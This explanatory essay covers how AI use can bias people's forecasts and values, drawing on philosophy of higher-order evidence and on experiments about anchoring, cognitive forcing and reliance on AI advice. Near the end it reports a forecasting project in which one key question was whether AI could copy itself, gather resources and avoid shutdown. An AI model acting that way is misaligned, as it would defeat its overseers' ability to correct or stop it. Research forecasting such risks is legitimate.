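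People who adopt a technology early are rarely typical. Suppose 10% of families choose an AI tutor and 80% of those are pleased with it. The pleased families make up 8% of all families. Without any information about the other 90%, the share of all families who would be pleased with the tutor could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

The philosopher Sarah Moss shows why even good statistics about other people may not apply to an individual. Suppose half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline an epidural can't assume a 50% chance of finding the birth miraculous. People often don't know which of their characteristics will affect their response to a transformative experience. A shy child and a talkative one might react very differently to an AI tutor, and researchers may not have thought to record which pupils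 were shy.

Some changes in values appear only once nearly everyone has the technology. The first owners of mobile phones could switch them off without offending anyone, because nobody yet expected people to be reachable. Similarly, a trial of AI tutors in ten schools can measure how much pupils learn, but not whether people will still respect teaching as a profession when every school has AI tutors.

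The observers' values may change as well. People whose values haven't changed can judge the early results, but there will be fewer of them every year if the technology spreads. Eventually most people who compare schools with and without AI tutors will have used an AI tutor themselves.

### Whether AI advice can fill the gap

A committee that can't predict its future values might ask an AI model to predict them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers how far this could work, assuming an ideal AI that has no biases and draws the right conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. Such an AI would be very useful for ordinary decisions, since it could find options a person had missed and estimate their outcomes. But Villiger concludes that it couldn't make a transformative choice rational, because the data needed to predict how the person would value the new life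 often don't exist. Since this limit applies even to an ideal AI, removing the biases from today's models wouldn't overcome it.

The conclusion depends on accepting Paul's account of the problem. If Chang is right that people can usually roughly estimate the value of a new experience from testimony and similar experiences, an AI could help them do it. It could also read thousands of interviews with families who already have AI tutors and find the ones most like a given family. That would reduce the committee's ignorance about what people will come to value. But more data wouldn't settle whether those later values deserve a quarter of the weight or a half.

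Villiger also describes how a prediction about someone's preferences can become accurate by changing them. Suppose a streaming service recommends a type of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. The viewer watches several more because they are easy to find, and people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Eventually the viewer prefers that type of film, and the recommendation looks correct. Similarly, if a school system predicted that a child would prefer to learn alone and therefore offered little else, the child could come to prefer it.

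### Learning and adaptation

Trains, vaccination and test-tube babies shocked people at first, but later generations took them for granted. Promoters sometimes cite such cases to argue that people always get used to new technology, so today's critics will too. Swierstra calls this the argument of habituation and objects that it gives people no part in deciding how their morals should change. Habituation is also weak evidence that a change is good, since people can get used to living beside a noisy road.

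A change in values is learning if people have found out something relevant, and adaptation if they have only stopped minding. Attitudes to smoking changed largely through learning. Hosts who offered cigarettes didn't want to harm their guests, so evidence of the harm would have given them a reason to stop by their own standards. The duty to be reachable by phone looks more like adaptation, because nobody discovered that it had been wrong to go out for an afternoon without one.

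This suggests asking whether people would have accepted the reason for a change before it happened. Suppose parents in 2036 no longer mind that children seldom work in groups. They may have seen good evidence that pupils who learn with AI tutors cooperate just as well when they grow up. The committee would accept that as a reason today, even though it might have expected the evidence to show the opposite. But if the parents have just forgotten what group work was like, the committee should give their approval much less weight.

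Brain death is a harder case because transplants weren't the only reason to redefine death. Critics say that the Harvard committee cared too much about the supply of organs, which would mean that doctors adapted the definition of death to suit a new treatment. Some members did want criteria that wouldn't hold back transplants. But doctors also needed to know how to treat comatose patients, whether or not anyone wanted their organs. Robert Schwab, a neurologist on the committee, had been studying brain activity as a sign of death since 1941, long before the first successful transplant.

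Nickel and colleagues describe the way out of moral uncertainty as inquiry, in which people try out new concepts and responses together until something resolves the problem. Inquiry differs from acquiring a new habit because people have to explain their answers to one another. But relief from uncertainty isn't enough to show that an inquiry succeeded, because people also stop worrying about a question when they stop caring about it.

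Under Swierstra's idea of technomoral learning, people should be willing to change the technology as well as their morals. After the drug cyclosporin made transplants much more successful, demand for organs exceeded supply. Some people in the Netherlands proposed technical solutions, such as artificial or animal organs. Others proposed new moral rules, such as presuming consent to donation unless a person objects, or giving organs only to people willing to donate their own. A society that considers both kinds of proposal can still decide that its old values were right and the technology should change. If schools found that AI tutors made pupils give up sooner on hard problems, they could ask for a different tutor before concluding that perseverance no longer matters.

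Judging a change by what earlier people would have accepted can also be too strict. Some of those who condemned women for buying pregnancy tests would have rejected any argument based on a woman's right to make her own decisions, and most people today think they were wrong. A change they would have rejected may therefore still be moral progress. It then helps to ask whether people who have changed their minds can still explain what they gave up. A parent who can say what group lessons were good for, and still prefers the AI tutor, has at least compared the two.

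## What to believe after learning that one's judgement was influenced

Suppose a committee member who favours AI tutors reads about the autocomplete experiment and realises that a chatbot may have influenced their opinion. They review the arguments for the tutors and find them as convincing as before. That could be because the arguments are good, or because the chatbot has made their weaknesses harder to notice. Philosophers working in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, have written extensively about what a person in this position should believe.

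### A pilot short of oxygen

A pilot in a small, unpressurised plane wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges and maps, does the calculation correctly and becomes 99% confident that she has. Then she notices that she is flying so high that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time.

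The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses this case to distinguish two kinds of evidence. The gauges and maps are first-order evidence, which is about the question itself. The altitude is higher-order evidence, which is about how reliable the pilot's reasoning is. It has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, and a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer. It also doesn't favour one answer over the other, since the pilot would have had just as much reason to doubt her conclusion if it had been that she would run out of fuel.

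Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues that the pilot should become much less confident even though her calculation is flawless, because she may have reasoned in a way that she herself would reject. He admits that this is hard, since people struggle to distance themselves from reasoning that seems perfectly good. The people in the autocomplete experiment had the same difficulty, and most denied that the AI had influenced them.

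On one view, a forecaster who learns that her judgement was influenced should lower her confidence to match her expected reliability, judged independently of the reasoning in doubt. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives the example of Alicia, who hears two facts about some people's birthdays from a reliable source. She correctly deduces a conclusion from them and is 99% confident of it. She then learns that somebody had slipped her a drug that makes people's confident answers to such problems wrong 30% of the time. She has taken the drug before, with the same results. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70%.

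Alicia can't rule out that the drug affected her today by arguing that her answer follows from the two facts. That argument relies on the same reasoning that is in doubt, and someone who had made a mistake could argue in exactly the same way. Christensen suggests that she treat herself like a measuring device and ask how often people in her condition are right when they are confident of an answer. By that standard, the pilot should be 50% confident that she has enough fuel.

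The independence requirement still lets people use facts about how they reasoned. Suppose two friends disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill. If one knows that the other often makes mistakes with sevens, and the bill is full of sevens, she can fairly trust the other's answer less. Similarly, a committee member could fairly point out that they formed their opinion of AI tutors before ever using a chatbot.

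Higher-order evidence can also raise an estimate. A walker who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and then learns that they are usually too optimistic about the weather, should put the chance above 50%.

### Why some philosophers trust the calculation

Thomas Kelly objects that ignoring evidence is irrational. The pilot can still see the gauges and maps, and they still support the conclusion that there is enough fuel. Kelly also thinks the independence requirement makes it too easy to be rational, because a pilot who botched the calculation could drop to 50% confidence and then seem as reasonable as one who did it perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replied in 2011 that a person who did every step properly would still be more rational than one who did not.

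Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) raises a more general objection in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*. Suppose the pilot's evidence logically guarantees that she has enough fuel. Believing what one's evidence guarantees seems to be a rule of rationality. If she should suspend judgement because of her altitude, rationality requires her to break that rule.

Adding an exception to the rule for people with hypoxia would not solve this, because the pilot could also get evidence that she had misjudged whether the exception applied. A further rule about when to use the exception would have the same problem. Either the series of rules never ends or one of them is immune to doubt, and if one rule can be immune, it is hard to see why the original one can't be. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of how higher-order evidence works avoid Lasonen-Aarnio's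 main argument, though they face other difficulties.

Critics of the independence requirement must also explain what the pilot should believe. Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson would have her stay confident about the fuel while accepting that her evidence may well not support being confident. In a 2005 paper on disagreement, Kelly leaned towards dismissing higher-order evidence altogether, but he later moderated his position.

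Sophie Horowitz has pointed out a strange consequence of separating the two beliefs, as Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson do. If the pilot does ten such calculations at this altitude and stays confident in every answer, she will believe she got all ten right. She could then conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her, without having checked any of the answers independently. A committee member would make the same mistake if they judged a chatbot's reliability by how often it agreed with opinions they had formed with its help.

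Lower confidence also improves the average Brier score, where lower is better. If many pilots at this altitude say they are 99% sure of their answers and only half are right, their average score is about 0.49. They would score 0.25 by saying 50%. The pilots who calculated correctly would do much better by staying at 99%, but pilots with hypoxia cannot tell whether they are in that group, because those who made a mistake also think they calculated correctly.

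The critics are right that the altitude is not evidence of an empty tank. It should make the pilot less sure that she has enough fuel, but it doesn't justify confidence that she has too little. The committee member's discovery that a chatbot influenced them is likewise not a reason to start opposing AI tutors.

The pilot has an advantage over the committee because she knows how often people in her condition get this kind of calculation right. METR's first trial gave software developers roughly comparable information by showing that a group of them had misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody has such a figure for ten-year forecasts about schools, so the committee usually knows only that AI influenced its members.

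### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

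All beliefs have causes, so having a cause can't by itself discredit a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a teacher might think AI marks essays well because they have checked 500 of its marks, and those checks are a good reason to think so. Cohen worried that going to Oxford had caused his belief without giving him any reason to think it was true.

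Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White thinks worries about influenced judgement get their force from something else, such as the fact that equally able people disagree. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, the lack of disagreement wouldn't make the population's beliefs any more reliable. This matters for a committee whose members all use the same chatbot, since they may agree because it influenced them all in the same way.

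Vavova's own account is based on the difference between possible and probable error. Suppose you take part in an experiment, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The researchers then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that led them to misread the data in favour of pet therapy. They can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that didn't see the images. Somebody might have manipulated the researchers too, but they have no particular reason to think so, while you have a 50% chance of being in the manipulated group.

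Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A stricter rule would make them revise it whenever they lacked independent reason to think they were right. Vavova rejects that rule because nobody could have such a reason for their beliefs as a whole. For example, nobody can prove, without relying on their other beliefs, that their whole life isn't a dream.

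What a committee member should do therefore depends on what they have learned about the influence:

- If they know only that a chatbot helped form their opinion, they have no reason yet to change it.
- If they learn that somebody had set the chatbot to favour AI tutors, they have a reason to move their opinion back towards its old position. The average shift in the autocomplete experiment gives a rough idea of how far, although one person's shift may differ a lot from the average.
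- If they learn that the chatbot is unreliable but not which way it errs, they can't correct their estimate in either direction. They can only be less certain of it.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", where learning about an influence on a belief gives a person reason to worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that it can also give them a practical reason to inquire further. A member who knows only that AI influenced them could reread the original studies behind a chatbot's summary without first deciding that the summary was biased.

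### Influence on the standards themselves

A technology can also change the standards by which people judge arguments. Elga imagines two versions of Cohen's story. In the first, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each university break them by trusting the local experts too much. In the second, the universities teach different standards, and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks Cohen should become less confident only in the first version, where he has evidence that he broke his own standards. In the second, he can only worry that his standards might be wrong, as anyone's might be.

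If a committee member accepts a chatbot's figure without a source but would have demanded one from a lobbyist, they have broken their own rules and should be less confident in the figure. Another member, who has come to care more about private help and less about group lessons, may be applying new standards consistently. On Elga's view, learning that AI tutors caused this change in values would not by itself give the second member a reason for doubt.

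By Vavova's principle, that answer seems too reassuring, at least for the real Cohen, who thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. If their students reached opposite conclusions, at least one university was leading its students to the wrong conclusion, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Similarly, if families with AI tutors value private help and families without them value group lessons, and neither experience is known to be a better guide, both groups should be less sure of their views. This argument assumes that there is a right answer, which is easier to accept about exam results than about the value of learning together.

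Schechter argues in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* that learning the causes of desires, emotions and concepts can undermine them as well. This happens when the causes give people reason to think there is no satisfactory explanation of how the desire or emotion came to be fitting. For example, parents have such an explanation if they stopped worrying about group lessons because of good evidence about cooperation, but not if they just got used to the change.

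### How much approval is worth

People who use a technology often come to approve of it, and their approval is evidence about the technology. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would have been to approve if the technology were bad. To avoid arguing about values, we can call an AI tutor "good" if pupils learn more with it, as measured by an agreed test, and "bad" if they don't.

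A reader starts with a 50% probability that the tutor is good. Teachers who use a good tutor approve of it with probability 0.9, and those who use a bad one approve with probability 0.2. The reader then hears that a teacher who uses the tutor approves of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

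Now suppose that teachers tend to approve of any tutor they use, perhaps because it makes the work less tiring, and that they approve of a bad one with probability 0.8. After hearing the same approval, the reader should put the probability that the tutor is good at 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%. This is up only slightly from 50%, so the reader has learned almost nothing, even though the teacher is just as enthusiastic as before.

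| Chance that a user approves of a bad tutor | Chance the tutor is good if the user approves | Chance the tutor is good if the user disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |

The middle row is also right for a reader who thinks the other two are equally likely to apply, since 50% is the average of 20% and 80%.

If using a product tends to make people approve of it, a complaint from a regular user is stronger evidence than praise. In the bottom row, praise raises the probability that the tutor is good by only 3 percentage points, while a complaint lowers it by 17. Each approval multiplies the odds that the tutor is good by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so ten approvals raise the probability to about 76%, which is still lower than after a single approval in the top row. Even that figure assumes the ten teachers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if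 the same product made the same part of their job easier.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the chance that people approve of an unhelpful tool. To estimate that chance, researchers have to find cases where other evidence shows that a tool didn't help and see what its users thought of it, because praise for AI can't reveal the chance by itself. In METR's first trial, for example, developers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, which suggests that the chance isn't always low.

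The calculation is least controversial when readers apply it to somebody else's approval, and harder to apply to their own reasoning. Alicia's answer followed logically from facts she was almost certain of, so the rules of probability require her to be almost certain of the answer too, yet 70% seems more sensible. Philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argue that almost all evidence is partly higher-order, which would make the difficulty widespread. Elmitt (2026) replies that people have confused two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that the usual rules are much safer than Hedden and Dorst's argument suggests.

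### Checking with the same faculties

Any check on the committee's judgement will also require judgement. Members who want to know whether AI has biased them have to read studies, remember what they used to think and decide which experts to trust. AI may have influenced all of this, as well as any further checks they make.

The philosopher William Alston called a general version of this problem "epistemic circularity". People can't show that their senses are reliable without using their senses, for instance to read the results of an eye test. Alston thought an argument that relies on the senses could still justify trusting them if they are in fact reliable. But this kind of argument can't distinguish reliable methods from unreliable ones, because a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball to confirm that the crystal ball is reliable.

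The committee can't respond by doubting everything, because that would remove its reasons for doubt. Its worry about AI rests on experiments that members read about and statistics they think they understood. If they can't trust any of their reasoning, they can't trust the reasoning that led them to worry. Vavova similarly argues that a person can assess evidence only against a background of other beliefs. If the committee sets aside everything it believes, it can't estimate whether it is likely to be wrong.

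Elga has argued that this also applies to values. Someone who set aside every moral belief would have no way to judge whether those beliefs were reliable. A committee can judge whether AI has made it undervalue group lessons only if it still trusts its views about other things, such as honesty, loneliness and what children need.

Doubt about one part of a person's reasoning is much easier to handle. Christensen describes a doctor whose patient may have one of two diseases. A blood test rules out the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. The doctor then learns that somebody has given her a drug that affects only complicated statistical reasoning. She can stay confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease but should be less sure about the second. Similarly, daily use of AI might change a member's idea of good teaching without affecting their ability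 to count pupils or compare exam marks.

It is harder to say what happens as the unaffected part shrinks. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has biased its forecast, and it asks some teachers to review the forecast, which they approve. Teachers whose judgement AI hasn't affected would approve an unbiased forecast 90% of the time and a biased one 20% of the time. Teachers whom AI has affected in the same way as the committee would approve either one 90% of the time.

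| Chance that AI has affected the reviewers too | Chance that the forecast is biased, after they approve it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% |

The review gradually becomes less useful, with no point at which the committee suddenly has to doubt everything. Even in the last row, where the members learn nothing from the review, they are no worse off than before it.

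This calculation works only if the committee can sensibly estimate the chance that AI has affected the reviewers. In Christensen's most difficult example, no such estimate is available. A researcher called Hui takes a drug that damages both her logic and her ability to allow for the drug's effects. She might decide to go with her first impression because she can't trust her corrections, but that decision is itself a way of allowing for the drug. Christensen doesn't know what she should believe. He admits that less extreme cases lie on a spectrum with hers, and that his account doesn't yet explain how to handle them.

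The independence requirement also seems to give people who accept it a reason to doubt it, because able philosophers disagree about whether it is correct, and such disagreement is higher-order evidence. Elga would exempt the requirement from itself, arguing that people can't coherently follow a basic method that would require them to abandon it. Christensen thinks people should follow the requirement even while they doubt it. They would then hold beliefs they suspect are irrational, which is partly why the critics' view of the pilot seemed strange.

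The committee can still correct itself in the ordinary way. Christensen suggests that people are entitled by default to some trust in their own thinking, and lose it only as they get specific reasons for doubt. The committee has such reasons to doubt some of its opinions about AI, but not its ability to read a table of exam results.

### Fear, unfamiliarity and never having used AI

Not using AI also influences people's judgement, so non-users differ from the pilot's colleague on the ground, who has the same evidence as the pilot and no impairment. Non-users may rely on old news stories, dislike the thought of learning a new system, or fear for their jobs. They also miss what users learn from experience, such as the kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong. Influence can improve reasoning as well as damage it, and Christensen compares the range to drinks from cognac to coffee.

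Strong dislike can distort judgement too. Christensen imagines a man, Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is sure that the president is a habitual liar. Isaac realises that his loathing may affect this opinion. He wants to reassure himself that people who disagree have fallen for propaganda, but his loathing probably makes that easier to believe as well. Similarly, fear of AI may make it easier for a committee member to believe that chatbots have manipulated AI's supporters, and enthusiasm may make it easier to believe that the critics never learned to use AI properly.

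The calculation about approval also applies to disapproval. Suppose unfamiliarity makes people who have never used an AI tutor disapprove of a good one with probability 0.8 and of a bad one with probability 0.9. If one of them disapproves, a reader's probability that the tutor is good falls only from 50% to 47%. If one of them approves, it rises from 50% to 67%, because approval is twice as likely for a good tutor (0.2) as for a bad one (0.1).

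People can sometimes show that their experience made them better judges. Vavova imagines that Oxford taught a psychology course on how charismatic teachers sway their students, and that Harvard didn't. Cohen could use what he learned in the course to argue that he was less likely to be swayed at Oxford, because that information didn't depend on the disputed distinction. A teacher who has used AI for a year can likewise cite the wrong marks they caught and how often such errors occurred, and someone who has never used it could check the essays concerned.

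## Ways to keep forecasts independent of the technology

Under Christensen's independence requirement, people must judge their own reliability without using the reasoning in doubt. The committee's members will find that hard if they have only their present opinions to go on. It becomes easier if they arrange their work so that they can check for AI's influence, for example by comparing their opinions with dated forecasts they made before seeing any AI advice, or with forecasts by colleagues who hardly use AI.

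### Writing the forecast down

Writing forecasts down protects committee members against faulty memory and against standards that change without anyone noticing. Before schools try a new AI tutor, each member writes down the probability that it will succeed, the reasons for that estimate and what would count as success, and somebody outside the committee keeps the dated copy. If a member wrote in 2026 that children should often work in groups and no longer thinks so in 2036, nobody can tell from the record which opinion is better, but the member will know that it changed and colleagues can ask why.

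Researchers can also use old forecasts to look for AI's influence on forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that AI models later gave to the same questions. But they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and chatbots had been widely available for only a few months.

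Forecasters can use a recorded forecast to detect only the technology's later influence on their judgement. The committee's members already use chatbots, so a forecast they write today reflects that use.

### Estimating before seeing AI advice

People who see a number before they think about a question tend to give estimates close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some participants saw a number before the background information and others saw it afterwards. On average, the first group's estimates covered 51% of the distance from that number to the true value, and the second group's covered 68%. If the number were 20 and the true value 60, the average estimates would be about 40 and 47.

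AI summaries can have a similar effect. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge Amazon products using customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The source people saw first had a lasting effect on their opinion. Reviews could still change an opinion that began with the summary, but the summary did much less to change one that began with reviews. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Committee members would therefore do better to read a study before reading a chatbot's summary of it.

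Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

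| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist bad AI advice, but when the advice was bad they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall, they were about as accurate as people who saw the advice immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a committee that lets its members choose how to consult AI may end up with the least protective method.

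Later experiments found that people who answer first also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In one experiment, people saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. They rejected more of the AI's mistakes but also more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly change.

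Whether answering first improves a forecast depends partly on how good the advice is, which the committee can't know for a ten-year forecast. It also depends on how much time the forecaster has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay recommending a decision. The researchers randomly assigned when each person could use a chatbot and how long they had to finish.

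| Average essay score | Ten minutes | Thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the first third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot for the last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| No chatbot | 2.8 | 5.8 |

A member who has ten minutes to brief a minister may do better starting with the chatbot. With half an hour, people who began alone seemed to do better, although the differences between individual thirty-minute groups were not statistically significant. People who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, while making about as many arguments. The committee has months, so its members can work out their own view first and then ask a chatbot for the best objections.

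Forecasters will probably need to look at the evidence before the AI's answer every time. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 Americans practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI, and those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first.

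The question that members ask about AI advice also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for writing tasks. Asking them to look for hidden assumptions reduced their overreliance on AI without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people thought it more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. In a forecast about AI tutors, a hidden assumption might be that every school can afford them.

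### Measuring how far advice moves people

People who write down their own estimate before seeing AI advice can still move a long way towards it. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI systems and then forecast again. They gave their first forecast a weight of only 0.35 in the final one. Experts do this too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway towards an AI's figure, whether or not that made them more accurate, and moved further under time pressure.

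Recording the first estimate at least makes this movement measurable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a standard measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A member who starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and ends at 55% has a weight of advice of 15/30, or 0.5. If the advice is very close to the first estimate, the ratio is hard to interpret, because a change of one point can look like complete acceptance. Even when the ratio is reliable, it measures how much the AI forecast influenced the member, not whether that influence biased the member's estimate.

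### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Estimating first can't remove the effect of years of daily use. The committee can look for that effect by comparing the forecasts of regular users with those of people who rarely or never use AI. A difference wouldn't show that using AI caused it, because people who choose to use AI may have been more optimistic about it from the start.

Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI would solve this problem, but METR found that many developers no longer agree to this. Researchers can instead offer a randomly chosen group help with using AI, and let everyone decide how much to use it.

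Suppose a free subscription and some training raise the share of teachers who use AI every week from 40% to 70%, and teachers who get the offer give forecasts 3 percentage points higher on average. The offer changed the habits of 30% of them, so the average effect on that 30% was 3/0.3, or 10 points. This assumes that the offer changed forecasts only by changing who used AI. If the training also included a salesperson's talk about the future of schools, the calculation would wrongly count the talk's effect as an effect of using AI.

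A trial that gives people a few months' access also can't reproduce the effect of growing up with AI tutors, so it might show no effect on forecasts even though ten years of use would change them.

### Mixed panels and declared interests

A panel that mixes teachers, economists and engineers is less likely to make one profession's mistakes. The committee can also include people with different stakes in AI and people who use it more or less often, so that no single kind of experience dominates. Keeping the mix is difficult. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 persuasion tournament, against 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. According to another comment, about 42% of the experts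 had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Those figures make it harder to treat the experts' forecasts as those of their whole profession, though they don't show that the experts were wrong. If the committee publishes the last forecast of everyone who leaves its panel, readers can at least see whether the people who left disagreed with those who stayed.

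Members should declare their investments, employers and funding, and any free products they get from AI companies, so that readers know where to look for bias. Declaring these doesn't remove the bias or show its direction. Disclosures about the AI itself can also change behaviour. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied on an AI less after hearing about values it might have, which could help if the AI is biased but do harm if its advice is good. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, so the committee shouldn't treat disclosure as a substitute for the other methods.

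Members should also declare how much they use AI, taking the figures from account records where they can. Their memories may be unreliable, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people underestimate the rate of AI use and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks.

### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

People with opposite views can also work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

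Half the participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other half were experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", which were questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100.

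Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how they would judge the long-run risk if the answer were "yes".

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change somebody's mind. In an example from the project, a worried participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a question will resolve as "yes" at 20%. A "yes" would lower that estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. An event that would change this person's mind completely but had a one-in-a-million chance of happening would score almost nothing on this measure.

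The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The discussions may have caused little of even that small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and no comparison group made forecasts without the discussions, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

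One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things that no single question would settle by 2030.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and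 the sceptics put it at 30%.

The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, so forecasts within a group may not be independent even when members make them separately.

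The participants were unusual because the organisers chose them for their disagreement. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the responses described a change in beliefs, 24% described no change and 41% described the result as complicated. For the committee, the method looks more useful for identifying where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

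### Base rates, short-range questions and several AI models

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Starting a forecast with one reduces the influence of a vivid demonstration or a persuasive chatbot. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt instructing AI models to begin with "the historical frequency of similar events". Committee members could do the same by checking how long computers, interactive whiteboards and online homework took to reach half of all pupils.

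The difficulty with base rates is deciding which events are similar. The sceptics in the 22-person project compared AI with most other changes in history, while the worried group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Experts can also know something that a base rate leaves out. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts' forecasts on some political questions were more accurate than simple base rates, even 25 years ahead, though much less accurate than their forecasts for two years ahead or less.

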